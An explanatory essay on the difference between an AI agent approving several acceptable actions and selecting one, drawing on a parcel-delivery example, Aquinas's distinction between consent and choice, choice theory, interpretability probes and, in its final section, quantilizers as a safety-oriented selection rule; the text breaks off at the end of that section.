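# How an AI Agent's Approval of Possible Actions Differs from Its Choice of One

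## What it means to approve an action and to select one

An agent can find several possible actions acceptable but carry out only one. It approves an action when it accepts it as one it could take, and it selects an action when it settles on that one to carry out. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas treated these as separate acts, which he called consent and choice, and some designers of artificial agents program them as separate steps. It is harder to establish whether anything similar happens inside a trained system that has no such steps written into it, because an observer usually sees only the action.

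### Four ways to send a parcel

Suppose an assistant, human or software, must get a parcel across town within 90 minutes for at most £15. It has four options.

| Option | Time | Price | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 30 minutes | £12 | Yes |
| Bicycle courier | 50 minutes | £6 | Yes |
| Van | 60 minutes | £14 | Yes |
| Post | 24 hours | £3 | No, too slow |

These are the assistant's candidate actions, the ones it is considering for this decision. A drone delivery that never occurs to the assistant is not a candidate, so the assistant neither approves nor rejects it. Of the four candidates, the assistant rejects the post and approves the taxi, the bicycle courier and the van, which form its approved set. This set consists of the candidates with t ≤ 90 and p ≤ 15, where t is the time in minutes and p is the price in pounds. Each verdict depends only on the option and these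 two limits, so the assistant can approve the taxi before it knows about the van.

Preference, by contrast, ranks one candidate above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from concepts such as "good", which evaluate one item at a time. An assistant that wants to save money prefers the bicycle to the taxi and the taxi to the van, while an assistant in a hurry puts the taxi first. The van comes last either way because it is slower and more expensive than the other two, but the assistant still approves it.

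Voting theory has a neat notation for this. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, hold that rankings and approvals are different kinds of information and that neither can be derived from the other. They write a voter's ranking from left to right and put a bar after the last candidate the voter approves. The thrifty assistant's attitudes then come out as:

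bicycle, taxi, van | post

If the budget falls to £10, the bar moves to just after the bicycle and the ranking stays the same. If the assistant is in a hurry, the taxi and the bicycle swap places and the bar stays where it is. Brams and Sanver assume that a voter ranks every approved candidate above every disapproved one. Ranking by price alone would break that assumption, because the post is disapproved but is the cheapest of the four, so the ranking here must also account for lateness.

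An assistant usually selects the option it prefers, so the thrifty assistant selects the bicycle. But if two taxi firms both take 30 minutes and charge £12, the assistant can select either without preferring it. Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with distinguishing this "picking" from choosing for reasons. An assistant can also select an option it doesn't approve. With a deadline of 20 minutes, no option qualifies, but an assistant that has to send something may still book the taxi as the least bad option.

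A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Quite different policies would book the bicycle here:

- A policy can discard every option that breaks a limit and take the cheapest of the rest.
- It can give each option a single score, say the price plus 1,000 for breaking a limit, and take the lowest. The bicycle scores 6, the taxi 12, the van 14 and the post 1,003.
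- It can be a lookup table with one entry for this exact situation, "bicycle courier", and compare nothing at all.

Only the policy that discards options and then ranks the rest produces an approved set as an intermediate step. The scoring policy produces numbers from which an outsider could reconstruct such a set, and the lookup table produces only the booking.

### What a selection leaves hidden

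Someone who sees only that booking learns very little about what else the assistant would have accepted. Even if the assistant selects only options it approves, the booking is consistent with eight approved sets, because each of the other three options may be in or out (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Four of those sets include the post, and an assistant with one of them does not hold to the deadline. Its record shows no sign of this until the day the bicycle courier is unavailable, when one assistant calls a taxi and another sends the parcel by post.

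The distinction between approval and selection matters in practice because anyone who relies on an agent, or wants to block one of its actions, needs to know what it would do instead. The action it took does not show this. Observing the agent's choices from different sets of options narrows down the possibilities, within limits studied closely in choice theory.

### What approval is not

Authorisation is permission that someone or something else gives to the agent. If the assistant's employer forbids taxis, the assistant may not use one, even though a taxi still meets the assistant's own standard. The employer may also permit the post, which the assistant rejects. In writing on AI governance, "approval" nearly always means authorisation. For example, the report on agents that accompanies *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "approval gates" for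 high-stakes or irreversible actions among its examples of human oversight. At such a gate, a person decides whether the action may go ahead, and this decision is separate from the system's own evaluation of the action.

Predicting that an action will succeed is also different from approving it. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes SayCan, a 2022 robot-control system, as selecting among predefined skills by combining a language model's predictions with an estimate of feasibility. The agent needs a standard to decide whether such an estimate is good enough for approval. For example, the assistant can reject the post even when it is almost certain that the post will deliver the parcel tomorrow, and it can approve a taxi that it thinks has only an even chance of getting through the traffic if the sender accepts those odds.

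The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's reflective endorsement concerns desires. On the view reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), an agent's standpoint consists of her highest-order desires about which of her first-order desires should move her to act. The assistant, by contrast, can approve a taxi without having any view on its own desires.

### Three tests

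For software, "approves" has to mean that some internal state or step has the same function as acceptance in the parcel case. Three empirical tests help to determine whether a given system has such a state or step.

The plurality test checks whether an agent can approve several options at the same time. The result is positive if, just before booking, an assistant has marked the taxi, the bicycle and the van as acceptable and the post as unacceptable. The result is negative if the assistant never has more than one option marked as acceptable. For example, it might consider the options in turn and book the first acceptable one, so that accepting an option and booking it are a single event.

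Two findings can be mistaken for evidence that a system approves several actions. The first is a list of scores. It shows that the system grades its options, but several high scores count as several approvals only if something in the system sets a threshold for acceptability. The second is a set of acceptable actions defined by the examiner. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model receives the full list of admissible actions and must name the agent's next one. The answer is correct if it falls within a set of acceptable actions, which in the simulated environments generally holds the first actions of all the shortest plans. This set can easily have several members, but the researchers computed it, and the model may have accepted only the action it named.

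The separation test checks whether approval can change while selection stays the same, and whether selection can change while approval stays the same. If the van's price rises from £14 to £16, the van drops out of the approved set, but the thrifty assistant still books the bicycle. If the price returns to £14 and the assistant is told to hurry, the approved set is the same as it was originally, but the assistant books the taxi. The result is positive if both kinds of change can be found. Changes that affect both approval and selection, such as the bicycle courier closing for the day, are not evidence either way. The result is negative if no change can be found that affects one without the other, because "approved" and "selected" would then be two names for the same state.

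The order test is whether approval comes before selection and helps to cause it, so timing alone cannot settle it. Suppose the assistant lists three acceptable options and makes its booking a minute later, and someone crosses out the bicycle in between. If the assistant then books the taxi, the list affected the booking and the result is positive. If it books the bicycle anyway, the result is negative, because the list came first but made no difference. The result is also negative if the assistant books from habit and judges the bicycle acceptable only afterwards, when someone questions the choice.

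A system can pass one test and fail another. For example, the assistant with the idle list passes the plurality test because it marked three options, but it fails the order test.

### Stage, component and description

Claims that an agent "first approves and then selects" conflate stages, components and descriptions. A stage is a period of time, with approval happening before selection. A component is a part of the design that does one job, such as a function in a program that returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable". A description is a distinction that an observer draws, and it can fit what a system does even if nothing inside the system matches it.

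A system can have a separate component for approval without having a separate approval stage. For example, a program might have one circuit that checks the limits and another that compares prices, both running at the same moment, and book the option that does best on the two results together. If a language model instead writes a list of acceptable options and then names the one to book in its next sentence, approval and selection are separate stages, but the same network does both. The lookup table has neither a separate component nor a separate stage for approval, yet an observer can correctly report that three options met the limits and that the table's entry was one of them.

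*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for comparing agents that run on language models, divides planning into proposing, evaluating and selecting actions, and allows these sub-stages to interleave or repeat. According to the paper, many early agents used the model only to propose an action or to evaluate a fixed set of actions. Even in an agent that has all three sub-stages, evaluation may produce only a score, which is not approval unless it is compared with a standard.

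Anyone can find the components of a hand-written program by reading its code. A trained network has no such code, so claims about its components or stages have to rest on experiments.

### Looking inside a trained system

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Its input is a description of the situation, coded as numbers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on. In a neural network policy, the last layer gives a number for each action, often a probability. For the parcel, it might give 0.70 for the bicycle, 0.20 for the taxi, 0.09 for the van and 0.01 for the post. These numbers alone don't show which actions are approved, because they include no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable actions. The van might have 0.09 because it counts as a decent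 reserve, or because training has not quite finished lowering its probability.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop. A program gives the model the task and a record of events so far, and the model writes text. If the text calls a tool, such as a courier's booking site, the program makes the call, adds the tool's reply to the record and runs the model again.

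A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its answer or action. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) counts traces among the things an agent can produce, alongside actions. Actions change the environment and bring back an observation, while traces organise information and plan. So when a model writes "the taxi, the bicycle and the van would all do", that sentence is an output, and the next output need not agree with it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) has a labelling category for one such mismatch. In its example, the agent's trace starts with the sinks and switches to the countertop as the place to look first, but the agent then examines a sink. The example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is reason enough not to treat a trace as a record of what the model approved.

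Researchers therefore also look at the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from them. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many situations, saves the activations, labels each case and fits a simple formula, commonly a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used such probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. The probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time, using activations from before the model had written any reasoning.

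A probe that works can still mislead. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives the example of a probe for the position of a target object. If the target in the training data was always a red mug, the probe may have learned only to find the red mug. A probe for "the van is acceptable" might likewise detect only the van's price. Even when a probe finds the right information, the network may not use it.

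Steering addresses that last problem. The researcher changes the activations along a chosen direction and checks whether the behaviour changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes one common way to find a direction, which is to take the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests. Another is to use the weights of a probe. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions, replacing the activations x with x + αw, where w is the probe's direction and α sets the strength of the push, positive towards "yes" and negative towards "no". The researchers also pushed along random directions, because any hard enough push might flip an answer just by disrupting the network.

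To run the order test on a network that books couriers, a researcher would look for a direction that represents "the bicycle is acceptable". The researcher would then push against that direction before the network makes a booking, and check whether it books the taxi instead of the bicycle. A random push of the same size should not change the booking.

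## Aquinas on consent and choice

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) distinguished consent from choice in the *Summa Theologiae*, a work of theology organized into questions, each divided into articles. Each article lists objections, gives Aquinas's own answer and then replies to the objections. The distinction appears in one of these replies, in question 15 of the part cited as I-II, within a longer account (questions 12 to 17) of how a person gets from wanting something to doing it.

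### From an end to an action

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* illustrates the account with Fifi LaRue, one of Ralph McInerny's characters. She sees a travel poster and forms the intention to holiday in Rome. She then considers how to reach the airport. A bus or a taxi would do, and she consents to both. Because the bus would be crowded, she judges the taxi better and chooses it. When a taxi comes, she commands the act of waving it down and uses her arm to wave.

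| Act | Belongs to | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Will | An end that reason presents as good | Pursuit of that end |
| Counsel | Reason | The intended end, and doubt about how to reach it | One or more means that would serve |
| Consent | Will | Counsel's finding about a means | An inclination towards that means as something to do |
| Judgement | Reason | The means under consideration | A conclusion about what to do |
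| Choice | Will | That conclusion, and the alternatives | A preference for one means over the rest |
| Command | Reason | The chosen means | An inner order to carry it out |
| Use | Will | The order | Movement of the limbs, faculties or tools |

Aquinas describes counsel in New Advent's *Question 14. Counsel, which precedes choice* as an inquiry that takes the end for granted and works backwards until it reaches something the person can do at once. People skip it when the matter is trivial or when a craft has already fixed the method, so a writer does not deliberate about how to form letters. In *Of Choice, Which Is An Act Of The Will*, his question 13, he defines choice as taking one thing in preference to another and says it follows a judgement of reason.

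Command comes after choice in New Advent's *Question 17. The acts commanded by the will*. Reason can state "This is what you should do", or it can move a person to act with "Do this", and its power to move her comes from the will. New Advent's *Question 16. Use, which is an act of the will* describes use as the will's application of other powers to the task. The will comes to want the means fully in choice and starts to carry them out in use.

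Many readers know this account as a table of twelve steps, which later commentators devised. The table adds some early acts, such as noticing that something is good and enjoying the thought of it, and pairs every act of the intellect with an act of the will. Farrell's *A Companion to the Summa, Volume II*, for example, lists counsel, judgement and command under the intellect, and consent and "election" (choice) under the will. Aquinas discusses choice first, then counsel, consent, use and finally command. When he sums up the order of the acts in question 17, he goes from reason's judgement to choice, command and use, and leaves out consent.

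The pairing matters because it puts consent before judgement. Wang (2008), in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, approvingly quotes Kevin Flannery's objection that this makes the intellect decide everything and leaves the will only to set the action in motion. Flannery's order is counsel, judgement, consent, choice. Question 15 partly supports him, since Aquinas describes consent there as applying the appetite to what counsel has judged, so some judgement must come first. But Fifi judges that the taxi is better after she has consented to both means. Perhaps reason judges twice, first that each means would serve and later that one is better. Aquinas has no separate names for these two judgements, and this has led to much of the later disagreement about consent.

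He also did not think that every act he named had to be a separate event. In question 17 he argues that a command and the act it commands are a single human act with several parts, though one part can precede another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the twelve steps as a logical reconstruction. People seldom rehearse them, just as speakers seldom rehearse the rules of grammar.

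### Consent to several means, choice of one

The third article of question 15 includes an objection that consent and choice must be the same thing if both concern only means. The reply, in the bilingual edition of Aquinas's *The Summa Theologica* (1947), concerns a case in which counsel has found several means to an end. If each of them pleases the person, she consents to each, but she still has to choose one: "after approving of many, we have given our preference to one by choosing it." The Latin verb behind "approving" is *placere*, to please. Choice adds to consent a relation between the thing chosen and the things passed over.

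Consent, as Aquinas defines it, meets the plurality test because a person can consent to several means at once. The means she has consented to are her approved set.

He then says that when a person approves of only one means, consent and choice differ only in how we consider them (*ratione tantum*), not in reality (*re*). We call the act consent because she approves of doing the thing, and choice because she prefers it to the options she does not approve of.

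Because of this concession, the separation test needs decisions in which the assistant approves at least two candidates, as it does the taxi, the bicycle courier and the van when the parcel budget is £15. When the budget is £10, only the bicycle courier qualifies, and on Aquinas's account approving it and choosing it are one act with two names. An experimenter who studied only decisions like this would find nothing that changed approval without changing choice, or the reverse, even in an agent that separates the two whenever it has several acceptable options.

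For Aquinas, choice also requires consent, because choice is consent with something added. Fifi can consent to the bus without choosing it, but she cannot choose the taxi without consenting to it. This conflicts with a case from the parcel example, in which no option meets a 20-minute deadline and the assistant books the taxi as the least bad option, without approving it. Aquinas would presumably reply that the assistant has consented to the taxi for the sake of a more modest end, such as getting the parcel there as soon as possible. The separation test doesn't depend on whether he is right, because it needs only a change in the agent's approval of options it doesn't select.

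In question 13, Aquinas holds that choice requires several things to choose from. He later points out in the same question that a person can also act or not act, so even someone who has thought of only one thing to do usually still has the alternative of not doing it.

### Why judging an action suitable is not consenting to it

Aquinas divides the powers of the soul into those that apprehend, such as the senses and the intellect, and those that incline towards things, which he calls appetites. The will is the appetite that follows reason. In the first article of New Advent's *Question 15. Consent, which is an act of the will*, he concludes that consent belongs to appetite.

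Aquinas argues partly from etymology. *Assentire*, to assent, means to feel towards something and implies some distance from it, while *consentire*, to consent, means to feel with it and implies a kind of union. He says the will consents and the intellect assents, because the will moves towards its objects and the intellect does not. He admits that Latin writers often swap the two words, and the etymology proves little by itself. His other support is a remark by John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, that a judgement without affection for its object falls short of what he calls a "sentence".

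Fifi might judge, correctly, that hitch-hiking would get her to the airport, yet be unwilling to do it. Her intellect has then assented to a claim about hitch-hiking without her consenting to hitch-hike. A delivery program that labels the van "within limits" has likewise recorded a judgement. For the label to resemble consent, it would at least have to make the program more likely to send the van.

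### Why animals do not consent

In the second article Aquinas considers the objection that animals must consent, since consent fixes the appetite on one thing and an animal's appetite is already fixed on one thing. He replies that instinct fixes the animal's appetite, so the animal is passive in this. A stick can touch a stone, he says, but only someone with the power to move the stick can apply it to the stone. Similarly, an animal has desires but doesn't direct them, whereas a rational being commands its own appetite and can apply it to this or that thing or withhold it.

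Another objector argues that without consent an animal would never complete an action. Aquinas replies that an action can follow from consent or from the mere impulse of appetite, just as hardness can come from heat, as in fired bricks, or from cold, as in frozen water. So one cannot infer consent from the fact that an agent acted.

Aquinas refuses to infer choice even from an animal's clever behaviour. One objection in question 13 describes a hound that follows a stag to a place where the road splits into three. The hound sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by exclusion. Aquinas attributes the order in the hound's behaviour to God, who made its nature. He compares it with an arrow that flies straight because of the archer, and with clocks and other machines, whose order comes from human skill.

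Aquinas's criterion for consent is demanding. An agent must see the action as a means to an end, be inclined towards it, and be able to apply or withhold that inclination. New Advent's text of question 16 makes the first condition a requirement for both consent and use. Westberg, in *The Relation of Law and Practical Reason in Aquinas*, explains this condition with the example of a running dog. An observer can say what the running is for, but the dog is not aware that its running serves that purpose. Simpson (2001), in *Thomas Aquinas' concept of freedom*, adds that humans can review their own judgement of whether an action will achieve its end.

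A fixed cutoff in a program would not meet the criterion, however many options cleared it, because the designer set the cutoff and the program can't withhold its response. It is less clear what would meet it. If a program revised its own cutoff for reasons, a critic could say that the designer had fixed the revising too. But Aquinas can't require an agent to control every earlier step that leads to its response. In question 17 he allows that the will's first act comes from nature or a higher cause, since otherwise each command would need an earlier one, without end.

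The weakest part of Aquinas's argument is his evidence about animals. He supports the claim that they do not choose by saying that all animals of one nature invariably act in the same way. This is doubtful, since two dogs can behave quite differently. But variation would not show that animals choose, because an animal that acted at random would have no more command of its appetite than one that always did the same thing. The plurality, separation and order tests require much less than such command, so a system could pass all three without consenting in Aquinas's sense.

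### Aristotle, Damascene and the final decision

Aquinas took his account of choice largely from Aristotle. His word for choice, *electio*, corresponds to Aristotle's *prohairesis*, and he quotes Aristotle's description of choice as the "desire of what has been already counselled". In these passages, Aristotle describes one act of desire after deliberation and mentions no act of approval before that desire.

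The extra act, which Aquinas calls consent, comes from Damascene. In the passages that Aquinas quotes, a man takes counsel and judges, then embraces what he has judged, which Damascene calls the sentence, and then chooses. Aquinas adds the words "that is, consent". The English versions have the man "approve" the judgement, which makes Damascene's sentence look closer to Aquinas's consent than it is. The Latin is *disponit et amat*, roughly "settles and loves". Damascene also writes there of a single judgement. The idea that a person might give the sentence to several means, and so still have a choice to make, appears only in Aquinas's reply.

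Aquinas's third source is Augustine. In the fourth article of question 15, Aquinas asks whether consent to an act belongs only to the higher reason, Augustine's name for the part of the mind that consults eternal things. He answers that a final decision always belongs to whoever has the highest place and judges the others, and that "the final decision of what is to be done is consent to the act". The Latin for "final decision", *finalis sententia*, uses Damascene's word again. This answer seems to conflict with the previous article, in which consent leaves a choice still to make, and with a passage from *De Veritate*, quoted by Wang, in which Aquinas describes choice as the final acceptance of something to be carried out.

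The best way to reconcile the two articles is to read "final" as referring to rank. The fourth article is about which part of the mind can overrule the others. Aquinas says that no judgement is final while it remains uncertain whether the higher reason will resist it. On this reading, Fifi's higher reason could consent to both the bus and the taxi, and she would still have to choose between them. Aquinas adds that the higher reason consents partly by failing to dissent, and a person can fail to dissent from any number of options.

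This reading has two problems. "What is to be done" sounds like one action, and failing to dissent is much weaker than the active command of appetite that Aquinas required when he denied that animals consent. Question 16 suggests another reading. He remarks there that acts of the will bear on one another, so that the will "consents to choose". Consent to the act could then be consent to the choosing itself. But he doesn't use that remark to explain the fourth article. The most likely explanation is that "consent" in question 15 covers both the acceptance of each suitable means, which he found in Damascene, and the mind's final yielding to a deed, which he found in Augustine.

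### Is consent redundant?

Critics have long suspected that Aquinas's account includes more acts than it needs. Di Basilio (2021), in *Aquinas's Theory of Decision and its Aristotelian Origins*, reports that some blame the surplus on an uncritical mixture of different traditions, and that commentators have called consent a useless duplicate of choice. Specialist studies of consent include Terence Irwin's essay *The Role of Consent in Aquinas' Theory of Action* (2010).

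Alan Donagan was one of the severest critics of Aquinas's account. According to Westberg, he accused Aquinas of "blunders" and tried to correct the account by making command coincide with choice. Westberg defends command because it controls how an already chosen action is carried out. Fifi, for example, has chosen a taxi but must still wave at the right moment. Donagan's complaint, as Westberg reports it, is about command, but anyone who merges command with choice will be tempted to merge consent with choice too. A defender of consent then has to show that it does something choice does not.

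Westberg's version has four stages: intention, deliberation where the case requires it, choice (or decision) and execution. Intellect and will work together in each, and consent has no stage of its own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows consent an auxiliary role in complex situations. Aquinas himself holds that consent is distinct from choice in reality only when more than one means pleases the agent, so the shorter version leaves nothing out of simple decisions.

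The charge that consent duplicates choice fails when a person finds several means acceptable. Fifi's consent to both the bus and the taxi shows that she would have accepted either, which her choice of the taxi alone does not show. Consent can also have effects before she has finished comparing her options. In the encyclopedia's example, she agrees to the bus, loses patience and hops on the first one she sees, though further thought would have led her to a taxi. Di Basilio also rejects the charge, and he defends the distinction by tracing consent to Aristotle, whereas the critics thought it was borrowed from elsewhere. Aquinas also has an answer for those who find the whole sequence too elaborate to be true of anyone, since he allows people to skip counsel and treats distinct acts as parts of a single one.

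Aquinas would find it harder to answer a subtler critic, who could grant that Fifi accepts the bus but argue that this means only that she would choose it if no taxi came. In that case, she need not have performed a separate act of consent. Aquinas's distinction between judging and consenting doesn't answer this objection, because the critic agrees that Fifi is willing as well as convinced. In the key text, Aquinas assumes that she has actually consented to each means, but he doesn't argue that she must have. To apply the order test to this question, one would have to remove her acceptance of the bus while she is still deciding and see whether what she does changes.

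### Whether reason or the will settles the choice

Suppose Fifi has consented to both the bus and the taxi. On the encyclopedia's reading, she then uses her reason to judge one of them preferable, and her will follows that judgement. Since Aquinas's own time, some readers have concluded that this leaves people no control over their choices, because people do not control the judgements that cause those choices. *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* calls this interpretation persistent and argues that Aquinas rejected any such determinism.

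Wang offers a different reading, in which reason reaches several conclusions at once and the will settles on one. His example is a woman who wants a salary and could become a teacher or a car mechanic. Either job would pay one, so her end doesn't determine which she should take. To conclude that she should teach, she must first include in her end something particular to teaching, and she isn't rationally required to do that. In Wang's view, she creates her preference by choosing, rather than discovering it first and then acting on it.

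Much in Aquinas supports this. He holds that reason can see any particular good as worth having in one respect and lacking in another, so only perfect happiness compels the will. If reason often fails to rank one option above the others, we would expect people to consent to several means at once. Wang also cites *De Veritate*, where Aquinas writes that however strongly reason favours one option, the person has not accepted it until the will inclines to it.

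That last passage also counts against Wang, because in it reason ranks one option above the others. In question 13, too, Aquinas says that choice follows a comparison and a judgement. Wang accepts part of this, namely that reason sometimes ranks the options and that a person may decide without really choosing when one is clearly best. But his claim that practical reasoning is always inconclusive goes further than the passages require. They support the weaker claim that a judgement of what is better never amounts to a choice, and that in some cases no such judgement is available.

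The two readings should differ most on exact ties. In question 13, an objector argues that a hungry man with equally appetising food on either side of him, at equal distances, cannot move towards either. Aquinas replies that nothing prevents the man from noticing some respect in which one portion is better, so that his will inclines towards it. The reply doesn't cover a man who looks and finds no difference. Because Aquinas defines choice as preference, he has no word for what that man does if he simply eats one of the portions. By contrast, the twentieth-century philosopher Joseph Raz allowed that a person can take one of several eligible options without preferring it.

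## Choosing one option from an approved set

Choice theory, a field of economics and philosophy, has a notation for going from accepting several options to taking one. A menu, S, is the set of options available at a decision. A choice function, C, takes a menu and returns its acceptable members, written C(S). A selection rule takes C(S) and returns one member of it. In the parcel example, the menu contains the taxi, the bicycle courier, the van and the post. C(S) might contain the taxi, the courier and the van, and the selection rule might be "take the cheapest", which returns the courier.

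Many economists use "choice function" for a rule that returns a single option, which merges approving options with choosing one. Here C(S) always means the approved set, which may contain several options, one or none.

### Good enough, unbeaten and best

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and knowledge look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. He called this satisficing. A satisficer sets a threshold for each thing that matters, here 90 minutes and £15, and accepts any option that meets every threshold. Its C(S) contains the taxi, the courier and the van.

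Satisficing makes most sense when options turn up one at a time. Someone viewing houses can't know whether a better one will come on the market next week, so stopping at a good enough house saves time. But an agent that stops at the first acceptable option fails the plurality test. When every option is in view, settling for the van looks odd, because the taxi and the courier are both faster and cheaper. The thresholds can't exclude the van because they don't distinguish between options that meet them.

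The economist Amartya Sen started from comparisons instead. Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y". Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on rational choice, writes Sen's maximal set as

M(S, ≻) = {x ∈ S : for all y ∈ S, not y ≻ x}

An option is maximal if no available option is better. The optimal set is stricter, because each member must be at least as good as every other available option.

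Suppose the assistant counts one option as better than another only if it is faster and no more expensive, or cheaper and no slower. Economists say the better option dominates the other. The taxi and the courier both dominate the van. Nothing dominates the post, because nothing else is as cheap. The taxi is 20 minutes faster than the courier but costs £6 more, so neither dominates the other.

| Option | Meets both limits? | Maximal? | Optimal? |
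|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bicycle courier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Van | Yes | No | No |
| Post | No | Yes | No |

The optimal set is empty, because no option is at least as good as all the others. An agent that acts only on an optimal option would therefore never send the parcel, while one that accepts any maximal option could send it but might use the post. The assistant has to use thresholds and comparisons together to exclude both the van and the post, which leaves the taxi and the courier.

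The two methods also differ in whether the result for one option depends on the others available. The van meets the limits whatever else is available, but it is maximal only when the taxi and the courier are both fully booked. A threshold therefore fits the ordinary idea of approval better, since an agent can apply it to one option at a time. Maximality only identifies the options to which the agent prefers no available alternative.

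The AI term "maximiser" can be confused with Sen's term "maximal". In AI research, a maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent looks for an optimal action, while Sen's maximal set includes every optimal option and often others as well.

Sen had a practical reason to prefer the weaker standard. A person may have to choose even if she has not finished judging, which the abstract of *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) calls "decisional inescapability". The parcel has to leave even if the assistant never works out whether 20 minutes are worth £6.

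### Rules with a second tier

If the first step leaves several options, an agent can apply another criterion to them. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of this kind for people with unresolved conflicts among their values. He counted an option as admissible if it is best under at least one weighting of the values, among the weightings the person still considers permissible.

Suppose the assistant scores each option as p + λt, where p is the price in pounds, t is the time in minutes and λ is the value of a minute in pounds. Lower scores are better. The assistant is sure that a minute is worth between 10p and 50p but can't narrow this down. At 10p, the courier scores 11 and the taxi 15. At 30p, both score 21. At 50p, the taxi scores 27 and the courier 31. The van and the post are never best in this range, so the admissible options are the taxi and the courier.

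Admissibility can exclude an option that Sen's definition keeps. If the menu also included an electric scooter that cost £10 and took 45 minutes, the scooter would be maximal, because the taxi is more expensive and the courier is slower. But it would beat the taxi only if a minute were worth less than about 13p, and the courier only if a minute were worth more than 80p. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so the assistant can be certain that at least one of the taxi and the courier is better than the scooter, without knowing which.

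Levi then allowed a secondary criterion to decide among the admissible options. One such criterion is security, which compares the options' worst outcomes. If bad traffic can stretch the taxi ride to 100 minutes but the courier's bicycle ride only to 60, the courier is the better choice on security. The post remains excluded even if it does best on the secondary criterion. The assistant books the courier but is still as undecided as before about what a minute is worth (λ).

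Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially rationalizable choice*, study rules that apply two or more comparisons in a fixed order. Each comparison is a "rationale", a relation P that ranks some pairs of options and may leave others unranked. With two rationales the chosen option is

γ(S) = max(max(S; P₁); P₂)

where max(S; P) keeps the members of S that nothing in S beats according to P. The inner step produces a shortlist and the outer step reduces it to one option. Manzini and Mariotti call this a rational shortlist method.

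Their example is an arbitrator who must pick one of three allocations, a, b or c. She first discards any allocation that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Here, the only dominated allocation is a, which c dominates. She then picks the fairest of those left, where a is fairer than b and b is fairer than c. From all three she picks b, because she discards a and b is fairer than c. Between a and b she picks a, between b and c she picks b, and between a and c she picks c.

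Her choices between pairs form a cycle, so no single ranking could produce them, although each step is reasonable. People choose this way quite often. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64 per cent of subjects produced at least one cycle among three options.

The rule still excludes some patterns. Suppose a commuter takes route B whenever B and one other route are open, but takes route A when A, B and C are all open. No two criteria in a fixed order can produce this. Since B wins against A alone and against C alone, neither route can eliminate B at either stage when both are present. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a pattern of choices fits a rational shortlist method exactly when it meets two conditions:

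- Expansion: an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two menus combined.
- Weak WARP, a relaxed form of the economist Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference: if someone chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that includes y, she does not choose y from any menu in between that includes both.

They illustrate the second condition with a diner who orders steak when the only other dish is fish, and still orders steak when a long list of pizzas is added. She should not switch to fish when the menu offers steak, fish and only a few of those pizzas.

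### Quantilizers

The best-known two-tier rule in AI safety is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a utility function seldom covers everything its designers care about, so the action that scores highest may be one they would hate. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of a base distribution and draws an action at random from that fraction. The base distribution might be how often people take each action.

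Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formula. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution. Starting from the action with the highest utility, the agent works downwards until the accumulated probability reaches q, and the action at which this happens is the threshold action. The quantilizer then takes action a with probability

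- Q(a) = D(a)/q if a ranks above the threshold action,
- Q(a) = 1 − (the sum of D over all actions above it)/q if a is the threshold action,
- Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it.

Suppose the utility function for the parcel rewards only speed, and the menu now includes a motorcyclist who jumps red lights. The base distribution records how often human dispatchers use each option.

| Option | Time | D | Q with q = 0.2 | Q with q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
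|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless motorcyclist | 15 minutes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Taxi | 30 minutes | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bicycle courier | 50 minutes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Van | 60 minutes | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post | 24 hours | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.2, the motorcyclist and the taxi account for 0.10 of the base probability, and half of the courier's 0.20 supplies the other 0.10. If two courier firms were tied at the threshold, Carey's version would order them arbitrarily. The closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids this by dividing the remaining probability between tied options in proportion to D. Firms with base probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 would then be chosen with probabilities of 0.375 and 0.125.

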